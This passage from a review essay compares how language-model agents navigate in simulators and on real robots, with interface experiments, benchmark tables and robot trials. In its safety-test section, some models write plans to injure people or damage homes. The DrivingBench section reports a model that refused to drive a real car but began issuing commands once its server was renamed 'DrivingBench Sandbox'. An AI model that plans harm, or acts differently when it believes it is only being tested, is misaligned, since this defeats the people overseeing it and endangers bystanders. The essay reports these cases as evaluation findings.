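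The waypoint predictors also missed some useful places, and ScoutNav's obstacle check regularly rejected the model's choice. These scores therefore still reflect some failures of movement, and even a model that planned perfectly might not reach 100%.

The third column gives somewhat better evidence, because the model still decides when to stop in every waypoint system. SmartWay with GPT-4o came near the goal in 51 episodes and succeeded in 29 of them. ScoutNav with GPT-6 Astra came near in 88 and succeeded in 86. A high ratio isn't always a sign of skill, since Open-Nav succeeded in 19 of 23 such episodes simply because it seldom got close. ScoutNav's software also forbids stopping at certain moments, so part of its success is due to the software. Still, ScoutNav got near the goal in almost nine of ten episodes and nearly always stopped there, which shows that it is much better at recognising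 that it has arrived.

GPT-6 Astra scored 86% in ScoutNav, about 10 points above its average with primitive actions in Zhou and colleagues' tests. This gap doesn't measure the model's weakness at step-by-step movement, because the test conditions also differed. ScoutNav ran the model at maximum reasoning effort and gave it four views, depth readings and a map, while Zhou and colleagues used the default effort and one camera.

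### Harmful plans that fail in the simulator

Confusing planning with execution can also make a model look safer than it is in safety tests. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave five older models harmless and harmful household instructions in 45 AI2-THOR scenes. The harmful instructions, if carried out, would injure a person or damage the surroundings or the robot. Each model wrote a plan in ordinary language, and a second language model translated it into commands the simulator could execute.

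A judge model, GPT-4, recorded whether each model refused or produced a complete plan, and the simulator recorded whether the plan worked. The results for Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4V-9B show why one needs both records:

| Model and instruction | Refused | Planned | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmless | 0% | 86.5% | 63.8% |
| Qwen, damage to surroundings | 3.6% | 89.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen, injury to a person | 46.4% | 52.9% | 0.2% |
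| GLM, harmless | 0% | 92.0% | 4.7% |
| GLM, damage to surroundings | 27.6% | 51.8% | 4.7% |

Qwen almost never injured anyone in the simulator, but it had planned to in more than half of the cases. GLM's rate of damaging the surroundings was 4.7%, but it also carried out only 4.7% of harmless instructions, so the low rate is not evidence of restraint.

Qwen's harmful plans failed more often than its harmless ones. About 74% of its harmless plans worked, compared with 19% of its plans to damage the surroundings. Liu and colleagues note that the simulator doesn't support every action and that an object may be in the wrong state. A plan to burn something can fail because the simulator has no command for it. The translation step, which the model being tested doesn't control, can also fail.

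AGENTSAFE can therefore show whether a model refuses a dangerous request and whether it will write a plan for one, but not how likely a physical robot would be to complete the plan. The planning column is more useful to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to connect to better movement software, since a better translator or controller could make many of those failed plans succeed.

### A test that could separate the skills

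A sound comparison would begin by giving every version of the agent the same views. Four conditions would then separate the information in the waypoints from the movement that comes with them:

1. The model uses primitive actions and sees four views.
2. It uses primitive actions and sees the same views with waypoint circles drawn on the floor, but it can't select them.
3. It sees the same circles and moves by selecting them.
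4. It sees the circles and can use either method.

The difference between conditions 1 and 2 would show how much the model gains from knowing which places are reachable. The difference between conditions 2 and 3 would show the effect of having software carry out the movement, but it would also include any harm from losing small steps, which condition 4 restores.

Testing each interface also requires baseline agents that can't plan from sight. One would choose at random among the same options and stop after a typical number of moves. Another would be the same model, given blank images along with the written directions and the direction and distance of each option. If this blind version scored nearly as well as the sighted one, the waypoint score would be weak evidence that the model can plan in a building.

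The next step is to replace one skill at a time with a perfect version. The simulator could ensure that the list includes an option leading towards the goal, move the agent without collisions, or identify the landmark in the directions. NativeEmbodied's tests are a small example, as they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one skill at a time. The oracle success rate already gives a rough estimate for stopping. With waypoints, perfect stopping would have raised Haiku 5.5's success rate from 59% to 67% and Opus 5.5's from 83.7% to 88.0%.

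Experiments should replace a model's skills with perfect versions in pairs as well as one at a time. Suppose a model scores 50% unaided, 60% with perfect movement and 65% with perfect choices. If the gains added up, it would score 75% with both. If it scores 90% instead, the extra 15 points appear only when both skills are good, so neither skill alone accounts for them.

Detecting such an effect takes more than 100 episodes. The effect combines four scores, and if each were near 50% and the runs were independent, the margin of error on 100 episodes would be about 20 points. On all 1,839 episodes it would be under 5 points, or somewhat more after accounting for clustering by building. At Opus 5.5's list price, four runs of the full set would cost about $1,250 to $1,550, depending on the interface. With Fable 5 and primitive actions, a single run would cost more than $6,000.

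## Do the simulator results carry over to real machines?

Simulator results carry over only partly to real machines. General-purpose models have steered a robot dog through doorways and a car round a course of cones, so they can also work outside the Habitat simulator. But a real machine can slip, catch its rear on a door frame or keep rolling while the model computes its next action, none of which happens in R2R-CE. When a research team ran two systems with similar simulator scores on the same wheeled robot, one succeeded more than twice as often as the other.

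### What Habitat leaves out

In Habitat's usual set-up, a command to turn 15 degrees turns the agent exactly 15 degrees. On a real robot, wheels slip, and momentum keeps the robot moving after a command ends. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists wheel slip, drifting position estimates and control lag among the reasons agents do worse outside the simulator.

The simulated body is also unusually easy to steer. It is a narrow upright cylinder, so it can turn on the spot anywhere it can stand. A long body needs more room because its ends swing outwards when it turns, and most of a robot dog's body is behind the camera, where the model can't see it.

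The simulated building does not change while the model computes its next command. In a real building, a person walking at 1.4 m per second covers 4 to 10 m during a model call of 3 to 7 seconds. A robot that waits for its next command may therefore act on an outdated image. A vehicle that keeps rolling during the call will also have changed its own position.

Most navigation datasets contain no moving people. Wang and colleagues report that crowds can hide the target, push the robot off its route and make it lose track of its position. In some of their experiments, agents changed route unpredictably after briefly losing sight of an object they were looking for. They don't report how often this happened.

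Training on simulated shortest paths also teaches a network little about keeping its distance from obstacles, because those paths pass close to them. An obstacle visible from across the room can drop out of the camera's view as the robot approaches, and a policy that keeps no memory of it may treat the way as clear.

### Walking bodies in simulated buildings

Researchers can measure some of these effects separately in a simulator with more realistic physics. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) moved R2R routes to VLN-PE, a platform that simulates the physics of humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots. A separately trained controller moves the legs. It couldn't handle stairs reliably, so the researchers dropped routes that included them. Volunteers also filled holes in the scanned floors that could have trapped a robot's foot. Both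 changes make the test easier.

Three networks trained for Habitat still did much worse on a humanoid. The researchers report a 34% relative drop in success, but the individual drops they list (10, 16 and 18 percentage points) are 40% to 50% of the original scores. NaVid, the strongest of the three, succeeded in 22.4% of episodes and fell over in 8.6%.

A cleaner comparison uses one small network design from 2020 and changes only how the humanoid moves. In the "gliding" version, software moves the humanoid without simulating its steps.

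| Movement in training routes | Movement in the test | Success | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gliding | Gliding | 21.3% | 0% |
| Gliding | Walking | 13.5% | 25.7% |
| Walking | Walking | 18.8% | 18.6% |

The network's success rate dropped by more than a third when it had to control a walking robot. Training on routes recorded by a walking robot recovered about two-thirds of that loss, perhaps because those routes included shaky images and imperfect steps. Even after this training, the robot still fell in almost one in five episodes.

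Camera height had a larger effect. With its original Habitat training, a fuller version of the same network succeeded in 16.0% of episodes on the humanoid but only 4.7% on a four-legged robot, whose camera is about half a metre above the floor. When the researchers trained the network on Habitat data plus routes from all three kinds of robot, the success rates rose to 26.9% and 23.8%. The low view evidently contains enough information to navigate by, but the network hadn't learned to use it from its original training.

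Dim light most affected NaVid, the model without a depth sensor. Its success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.0%, while the rate for a network that also received depth readings fell by only 1.4 points.

Newer policies have the same difficulty with unfamiliar bodies. *HumanoidVLN* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) ran four trained policies on four simulated humanoids. JanusVLN did best on every robot, but its success rate ranged from 29% to 50% depending on the body. All four policies did worst on the Unitree H1, the tallest robot at 1.80 m.

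The H1 robot fell at least once in 71% of episodes with NaVILA, 65% with StreamVLN and 31% with JanusVLN. The same controller turned all three policies' commands into steps, so whether the robot stays upright seems to depend partly on which movements the policy chooses.

Pham and colleagues also ran DualVLN on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid for 20 episodes. The robot's final distance from the goal differed from the simulated distance by an average of 0.68 m, and the two were strongly correlated (r = 0.935). A simulator that models walking can apparently predict real runs fairly well, although this pilot covers only one policy on one robot.

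Neither study includes a model that exceeds 80% on R2R-CE. Claude Fable 5 scored 84% in VLNVerse, which also models collisions. This suggests that strong general-purpose models may lose less performance than the networks in those studies did.

### Waypoints against small steps on a wheeled robot

The survey by Wang and colleagues, which has the same first author as the VLN-PE study, compares two systems on a physical robot. CLASH uses waypoints and calls the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while JanusVLN is end-to-end and outputs primitive actions.

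The two systems attempted the same ten tasks in each of ten places, including laboratories, libraries, cafés, homes and a garden. Each system had one attempt per task, for 200 trials in total. The places were new to both systems. Of each system's 100 tasks, 70 gave the robot step-by-step directions, 20 gave it a vaguer request, such as a tired person asking to go to the bed, and ten required it to go somewhere and come back. A collision ended the trial immediately.

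| Result | CLASH, waypoints | JanusVLN, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the simulator | 66% | 61% |
| Success on the robot | 51% | 22% |
| Success, and the place fits the instruction | 37% | 17% |
| Came close enough to the goal at some point | 67% | 27% |
| Trials with a collision | 7% | 51% |
| Success with step-by-step directions | 63% | 21% |
| Success with vague requests | 35% | 25% |
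| Success when asked to return | 0% | 20% |

The 29-point difference in overall success is well outside the margin of error of about 13 points. The other counts imply that CLASH succeeded in 44 of the 70 tasks with step-by-step directions and JanusVLN in 15. CLASH therefore did about as well on these tasks as it had in the simulator, while JanusVLN's success rate fell by about two-thirds. The real routes weren't copies of the simulated ones, so the close match for CLASH may be partly luck.

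Collisions account for most of the difference between the systems. Of JanusVLN's 78 failed trials, 51 ended in a collision. Habitat would usually have let the robot slide along the obstacle and continue. Among trials without a collision, CLASH succeeded in 51 of 93 (55%) and JanusVLN in 22 of 49 (45%), a gap that could be due to chance. The trials without collisions were probably easier, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of planning, but it suggests that CLASH gained more from avoiding obstacles than from choosing better destinations.

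CLASH also had much better equipment. It used a panoramic camera, a laser scanner, a SLAM map and a record of the places it had visited, whereas JanusVLN had one forward-facing camera. Wang and colleagues caution that the results don't isolate the effect of the architecture. An end-to-end policy with a separate collision check might close much of the gap, but they didn't test one.

CLASH had no collisions in eight of the ten places. In the other two, it hit parts of stairs below the plane its laser scanned. The map showed those spots as free floor, and the waypoint selection did not reject them. The part of the system that is supposed to make movement safe failed, so the robot could have hit a step even if the VLM had chosen a sensible direction.

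CLASH also had trouble stopping. It came close enough to the goal in 67 trials, stopped within 3 m in 51, and stopped somewhere that matched the instruction in only 37. A robot told to stop outside a door, for example, could stop just inside it and still be within 3 m of the goal. On vague requests and return trips, both systems often passed through the right area and kept going until they reached the step limit. JanusVLN succeeded on two of ten return trips and CLASH on none, but that is too few trips to show that JanusVLN is better at them.

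Waypoints also reduced the total time spent waiting for the models, because CLASH needed far fewer decisions, although each one took longer. These timings exclude the delay between the robot and the remote server, which Wang and colleagues say could slow the robot substantially.

### Thirty-one trials on a robot dog

Zhou and colleagues tested their minimal interface on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which Claude Fable 5 steered in small movements. They ran 26 trials in a furnished laboratory and its corridor, and five on an office floor.

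| Kind of task | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct route | 5 | 4 succeeded, 1 partly succeeded |
| Conditional instruction | 4 | 4 succeeded |
| Finding one particular object | 3 | 2 succeeded, 1 failed |
| Going somewhere and reporting | 4 | 4 succeeded |
| Delivery | 1 | 1 succeeded |
| Multi-stage route | 6 | 3 succeeded, 3 failed |
| Counting | 2 | 2 failed |
| Doorway | 6 | 3 succeeded, 2 failed, 1 camera fault |

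The table doesn't give a success rate for the robot. The researchers designed the tasks by hand, decided as they went how hard to make them and how often to repeat them, and judged the outcomes from stored images and motion reports. The robot carried nothing in the delivery task, because the model's instructions were to assume it had picked up the object.

In one conditional task, the model was told to go to a purple mouse pad if 1 + 1 is 3 and to yellow tape otherwise. It turned round, as instructed, and drove to the tape. Another task depended on whether it could see one rubbish bin or several. The model also recognised itself in a glass door and found the person wearing white shoes.

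Two trials showed the clearest problem with the robot's body. Both had the same starting point and the same instruction to leave through a door, turn left and walk to a cardboard figure. In the successful trial, the robot walked fully through the doorway before turning. In the other, the model turned the robot while its rear was still in the doorway. The rear caught on the edge of the wall, the model misjudged the robot's position, and the researchers eventually stopped the run.

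The camera image already showed open floor, so it gave the model no sign that it was too early to turn. The model can sometimes work this out. When the robot got caught in a similar way at a kitchen doorway on the office floor, the model identified the robot's unseen rear as the likely cause and freed it with small turns.

Another doorway trial failed because the motion report gave the requested movement instead of the actual one. The model requested a turn of about 90 degrees, but the robot turned only about 11, and the model continued as if it were facing the right way. An error of 79 degrees puts a robot 3.8 m from its intended position after 3 m of walking. The simulated tool also reported the requested movement when a forward step was blocked.

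A waypoint system that measured the robot's heading could have corrected this turn, and a path planner that knew the length of the body could have delayed the turn in the doorway. Neither would have helped much with most of the other failures. Of the eight trials that failed outright, six involved remembering or identifying something:

- On one counting task, the model had to turn after passing two pillars but turned after the third.
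- On the other, it kept recounting the same stools and never settled on a number.
- On three multi-stage routes, it mistook a monitor cart for a robot arm, returned to the wrong chair, or skipped the part where it had to go round a remote control.
- On one search for a particular object, it chose the wrong chair from several similar ones.

This resembles the simulator results for Claude Opus 5.5, which failed more often because of wrong landmarks than because of blocked movement. The comparison is loose because Zhou and colleagues chose the robot tasks partly to provoke particular difficulties. They also ran the robot trials with Fable 5, which did clearly worse on R2R-CE than the best models of October 2026.

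### A car that doesn't wait

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler) gave general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla. The car had to follow a course marked with cones and finish in a marked bay. The model has three tools: one to observe, one to set the car's motion and one to stop immediately (钛媒体, *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？*, 2026). A motion command specifies the steering, the speed and how long to drive. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, converts the command into steering, acceleration and braking.

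The course was in a car park and about 130 m long, with a lane 8 m wide, according to 新智元's *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！*. The car couldn't exceed 3.5 m per second, and a researcher sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake. The model received images from two cameras, the car's speed and the steering wheel angle.

Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could learn from its earlier failures. Progress is the share of the course completed while staying within 4 m of its centre line. In late September 2026, the leaderboard listed four models:

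| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Darth Sahara (2026) notes in *Учёные «посадили за руль Toyota» флагманские ИИ-модели* that most attempts ended at the first bend. The car driven by GPT-5.6 Sol travelled 15 to 17 m each time but got credit for only about 8 m of the course, which suggests that it left the lane early and kept going.

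Delay is a much bigger problem for the car than for the robot dog, because the car keeps following its last command while the model works out the next one. At maximum speed, it would travel 10 to 25 m during a delay of 3 to 7 seconds, more than enough to leave the lane on a bend. Delays could easily be longer over a phone hotspot.

GPT-6 Astra finished its 134.7 m drive in 5 minutes 22 seconds, averaging 0.42 m per second including any pauses. At that speed, the car travels only 1.3 to 2.9 m during the same delay. 钛媒体 attributes the success to the model learning to slow down. Astra issued 24 commands, about one every 13 seconds. That interval worked in an empty car park, but a person could step in front of the car between two commands.

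The test also depended on the model's willingness to drive. 新智元 reports that Astra repeated the rules and said it was ready, but then refused to issue commands to a real car. It started issuing them after the researchers renamed the server connected to the car "DrivingBench Sandbox". The new name may have led Astra to treat the car as a test environment, although the car was real and a human was still supervising. A simulator score wouldn't show this kind of refusal, or how easily a misleading label might overcome it.

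The ranking on the course also differed from the simulator ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than GPT-6 Astra on R2R-CE but completed less than half of the course in its best attempt. A higher score in Habitat therefore doesn't guarantee better control of a machine that keeps moving. With only two or three linked attempts per model on a single course, the results don't show that Astra is generally the better driver.

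## Should planning and motor control be separated at all?

Even the models that steered the robot dog and the car left some motor control to other software, so the disagreement is about how much the model should control. Some researchers want the model to only choose where to go. Others train one model to output the movements. A third group lets a general-purpose model decide how to move each time, with waypoints as one of its tools.

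### Leaving all movement to other software

Li and colleagues, who built the map-based system described earlier, argue for complete separation. In their view, VLMs understand scenes and directions well but have little grasp of 3D geometry, so they shouldn't have to output movements. In their system, the VLM only picks numbered points. Without any navigation training, it succeeded in 47.9% of episodes on R2R-CE and 41.8% on RxR-CE.

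*C²Nav* (2026) applies an even stricter rule. During a trip, the VLM can only pick among options, and a fixed controller supplies every distance and angle. A VLM that is bad at judging metres therefore can't spoil a move by giving the wrong length.

The best evidence that separation makes learning easier comes from small networks that researchers trained both with and without it. *Narrowing the Gap between Vision and Action in Navigation* (Zhang and Kordjamshidi, 2024) lists results for four such networks, which succeeded in 41% to 52% of R2R-CE episodes when they chose waypoints but only 23% to 35% when they output primitive actions. Training with primitive actions was also slower, because each route contains about ten times as many decisions.

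Waypoint decisions are also easy to inspect. When the model in the map-based system picked the wrong door, for example, its answer was a single wrong number, which is easier to find than the same mistake in a list of 30 turns and steps. A designer can also keep the same VLM for a new robot and change only the controller and the robot dimensions used in the obstacle check.

### One model that outputs the movements

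In *SimpleVLN*, Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary VLMs to output small movements without adding special navigation parts. The model receives the directions, the current image and up to eight earlier images spread over the trip. It outputs a short series of primitive actions, then gets a new set of images. It has no map, depth reading or record of its past actions.

The best version, built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, succeeded in 76.7% of R2R-CE episodes and 80.1% of RxR-CE episodes. These results are strong evidence that a trained model can handle the small movements itself.

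Training had three stages. The model first copied expert routes, then learned from a mix of its own routes and correct ones (a form of DAgger). In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks and training strengthened whatever led to a reward, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure. A 4-billion-parameter version reached 57.9% after copying, 65.4% after DAgger and 73.8% after reinforcement learning.

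In a smaller test, the same model scored 53.6% when each answer contained a series of actions and 45.6% when it contained only one. A series shares one advantage of waypoints, fewer decisions per trip, but needs no predictor or path planner.

### How Mistral trained Robostral Navigate

The French company Mistral AI announced Robostral Navigate in July 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and uses one colour camera, but it is only partly a one-model system. Every two seconds, the VLM picks a place to go. A much smaller network turns that choice into a short path ten times a second, and a robot-specific controller follows the path.

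For *Robostral Navigate*, Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) started from a VLM that could already point at, count and locate objects. They generated about 2.4 million trajectories in 350,000 simulated scenes. At each step, the correct answer is the furthest point on the route still visible to the camera. The model gives that point's position in the image and in metres, along with the heading the robot should have on arrival. If the next point is out of view, as in about 10% of the data, the model gives only the position in metres and the heading.

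Normally, each step of a trip is a separate training example that repeats all the earlier images. For a trip with 40 images, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 images. The researchers packed the whole trip into one sequence, so each image appears once. The sequence also contains the correct answers for earlier steps, which won't be available on a real trip, so the researchers blocked the model from using them. Packing cut the training input by a factor of 22 and the training time from months to days.

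Shortest paths don't show how to search or recover from a mistake, so the researchers added reinforcement learning on 35,000 tasks that the model often failed. The reward for an attempt is

−max(2, *d*)

where *d* is the shortest-path distance in metres between the final position and the goal. Stopping 20 m away earns −20 and stopping 5 m away earns −5. Anything within 2 m earns −2, so the model gains nothing by edging closer when it could stop. SimpleVLN's reward, by contrast, treats a stop 3.1 m from the goal the same as one 20 m away.

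This stage raised Robostral's success from 73.4% to 77.4% on R2R-CE and from 71.2% to 75.1% on RxR-CE. The 77.4% was the model's highest R2R-CE score in the test buildings during the run. If the researchers chose the final version for that reason, that score is slightly inflated.

Mistral AI's original announcement, *Robostral Navigate*, gave a score of 76.6% and a training set of 400,000 trajectories from 6,000 scenes. If those figures describe an earlier training run, using six times as many trajectories raised the score by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

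The benchmark didn't test the small network or the robot's controller, because Habitat's path planner moved the agent. SimpleVLN scored only 0.7 points lower while choosing every small movement itself, so these scores don't show that either design is better.

### Qwen-RobotNav and the two speeds of InternVLA-N1

Qwen-RobotNav handles more of the movement in one model, which outputs a short path of eight positions with headings. According to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter version succeeds in 72.1% of R2R-CE episodes with several cameras and 65.7% with one. The one-camera score is well below SimpleVLN's and Robostral's.

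About 15% of its training data consists of questions and answers about images, because models that train only on routes tend to lose the general spatial reasoning that made a VLM useful. Training one model for many robot tasks and bodies may also weaken its navigation. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which is trained this way, scored 57.5% on R2R-CE.

InternVLA-N1 is a trained system that still separates planning from motor control. Its navigation part is DualVLN, described earlier, in which a slow VLM picks a pixel and a fast network plans a path to it. Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Ground Slow, Move Fast*, trained the VLM first, then froze it and trained the fast network, which receives new camera images and a compact summary of the VLM's internal state. That summary can carry more information about the instruction than a single pixel.

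Their experiments give some support to both sides. The researchers completely separated planning from motor control by replacing the fast network with path planners that received only a target point. Success on a simulated robot fell from 63.6% to 58.7% with one planner and 47.1% with the other, even though both had exact depth readings. A small error in the chosen pixel can put the target on an obstacle, and the fast network corrected for that better than the planners did.

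But training both parts together in a single stage also worked worse. The fast network learned much more slowly, and the VLM performed less well in new buildings. When trained separately, the fast network did well with only 1% of the VLM's routes, and using more than 10% hardly helped. These results support training the parts separately but passing more information between them than a single point.

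Running planning and control at two speeds should help most when people are moving about, but the evidence for that is weak. When Wei and colleagues placed simulated people along the R2R-CE routes, DualVLN's success rate fell from 64.3% to 37.2%. Its rate of collisions with people was 35.4%, close to the 36.4% for StreamVLN, which has no fast network.

DualVLN's overall score of 64.3% is also well below SimpleVLN's, but most of that gap probably comes from SimpleVLN's newer base models and reinforcement learning. A SimpleVLN version built on the same model as DualVLN, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 59.1% without reinforcement learning. The two systems also used different training data, so these scores don't show whether separating planning from motor control helps or hurts.

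### Putting a general model in charge

Zhou and colleagues argue that the model that reasons about the route should also direct every action, so that reasoning and control stay aligned. The model can then decide when to look, check or change its plan, and use waypoints only where they help. Their best evidence is that Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88% with optional waypoints and SLAM tools.

A trained navigator can itself be one of the tools a general model calls. In the Qwen Team's version, Qwen3.6-Plus calls Qwen-RobotNav with a short instruction, the kind of task (such as following directions or searching for an object) and settings for how much visual history to use. Qwen3.6-Plus then receives a brief record, for example that the robot entered the kitchen, checked the counter and table, and saw no mug. If the record isn't enough, the model can request stored images.

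This arrangement, in which a general model plans and a trained model moves, isn't clearly better than a general model working alone. On HM-EQA, the benchmark of questions about buildings, Opus 5.5 scored 81% with small movements, and this arrangement scored 76.7%. With 100 questions, that difference is well within the margin of error.

### When the agent doesn't arrive as planned

A plan made of waypoints assumes that the agent will reach each one. Shi, Chu and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Waypoints* that a chosen waypoint may lie inside an obstacle or behind a barrier. In one example, a low wall divides a small church, and older predictors propose waypoints on the far side because the cameras can see over it. The agent may also stop somewhere other than the chosen waypoint. A single point also can't express an instruction such as passing close to a table, so the controller may swing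 wide around the table.

Their remedy, published in June 2026, offers whole paths instead of points. A predictor proposes several directions and lengths. For each one, a diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a path, while a local map made from depth images steers the path away from obstacles. Another trained network compares the paths using the camera images along each, and the agent follows the chosen one.

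Replacing the new predictor with an ordinary waypoint predictor lowered success on R2R-CE from 60.3% to 58.7% and raised collisions from 0.004 to 0.12 per action. The new predictor put 95.8% of its proposals on open floor, compared with 87.3% for SmartWay's. That comparison may favor the new predictor, because its figure seems to include points along each path, and points near the agent are usually unobstructed.

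Whole paths therefore prevented about 97% of collisions but raised the success rate by only 1.6 points, so blocked moves apparently don't ruin many trips in Habitat. The benefit could be much larger on a real robot, where hitting furniture can end the trip. Success was highest when the map steered paths away from obstacles during only the first three steps of the diffusion process. More guidance further reduced collisions but lowered success.

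Defenders of waypoints can reply that small errors in arrival rarely matter, because the model gets new images wherever the agent stops and can choose again. Some systems also check the path before each move. This reply is reasonable when the agent stops half a metre short, but weaker when it ends up facing a different doorway. It also doesn't address directions that specify how to pass something.

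*Uni-LaViRA* raises another objection, that a trained predictor is tied to the kind of environment it learned from. This is an argument against trained predictors, not waypoints in general, because pixel pointing and maps built during the trip avoid the problem.

### Learning to choose views but not to move

Zhang and Kordjamshidi object that a waypoint network that learns only to pick views gets no practice with the turns and steps needed to reach them. It may therefore miss the connection between the words in the directions, what the camera shows and how the body moves.

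They added a decoder, a part of the network that outputs the small movements leading to the chosen view, and trained it together with the choice of view. If the view lies 30 degrees to the left and 0.9 m away, the correct output is two left turns and three forward steps, ignoring the remaining 0.15 m. At test time, the agent can either pick a waypoint or follow the decoder's movements.

The table shows results for one of their networks, HAMT. The researchers also gave the waypoint predictor better image features and hid obstacles from it, so the last row combines several changes.

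| Version | Success choosing waypoints | Success with small movements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 35% |
| With the decoder | 52% | 43% |
| With the decoder and a better predictor | 54% | 44% |

The decoder made the network much better at moving but didn't by itself improve its choice of waypoints. A better predictor without the decoder scored 53%, so the decoder may have added one point, which is too little to distinguish from noise. This experiment gives little evidence that practising small movements improves planning, though the objection sounds reasonable.

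Even the 8-point gain in movement may have a simpler cause. The original network output one action at a time, while the decoder outputs a whole sequence. That change also produced an 8-point gain in SimpleVLN, which doesn't use waypoints.

The network still did 10 points better with waypoints than with its own movements. In 2024, that was a good reason to keep planning and motor control separate. The reason is weaker now that SimpleVLN exceeds 75% with small movements, although it is a far larger model with much more training.

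### Data, cost, speed and new bodies

| System | What the VLM outputs | Navigation training | R2R-CE success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' map system | A numbered point | None | 47.9% |
| InternVLA-N1 (DualVLN) | A pixel and a summary of its internal state | Routes for the VLM, fewer for the fast network | 64.3% |
| Qwen-RobotNav | A path of eight points | 15.6 million samples | 72.1%, several cameras |
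| SimpleVLN | A series of small movements | Expert routes, DAgger and reinforcement learning | 76.7% |
| Robostral Navigate | A pixel and a distance | 2.4 million trajectories and reinforcement learning | 77.4%, simulator's path planner |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Small movements or a waypoint | None by the testers | 88.0%, sample of 100 |

The amounts of data aren't directly comparable. Qwen-RobotNav's total includes 5.6 million samples for following directions, but the Qwen Team made these from only about 30,000 routes by cutting each route into steps, making the images more realistic and rewording the directions. The designer of a system that uses a general model doesn't need to supply such data.

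Training can still be cheaper for someone who runs many robots. Training the largest Qwen-RobotNav took 2,816 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which is about $8,400 if an hour costs $3. The same money pays for about 40,000 trips using Opus 5.5 with small movements, at 21 cents a trip. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day would reach that number in 40 days. The break-even point is actually later, because this estimate leaves out the cost of creating the data, failed experiments and the computers that run the trained model.

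Trained models are also much faster than the large general models, which took several seconds per call. On the same processor, the 4-billion-parameter SimpleVLN took 0.29 seconds per series of actions and DualVLN took 0.68 seconds per decision. DualVLN's fast network keeps updating the path while the VLM decides, so the robot doesn't have to wait. SimpleVLN ran on a computer carried by a four-legged robot, which avoids network delays.

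DualVLN provides the clearest evidence on transfer to new robot bodies. It succeeded in 51.6% of episodes on a simulated walking humanoid without training on that robot's routes, more than twice NaVid's rate. Wei and colleagues also ran it on wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots.

Mistral's researchers varied the robot's width, camera position and height (from 0.4 to 1.8 m) during training. They then used the same two networks on two very different robots and changed only the controller. The paper doesn't give success rates for those robots, so it shows the transfer is possible but not how well it works. According to the Qwen Team, Qwen-RobotNav needs only a new prompt to work on a new kind of robot.

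A new controller isn't enough when the robot's body affects which route is right. Robostral's small network receives the robot's height and radius, but its VLM gets only the directions and the images. These don't indicate whether the robot can climb stairs, so the VLM could lead a wheeled robot to a staircase. With a general model, the designer can include this information in the prompt.
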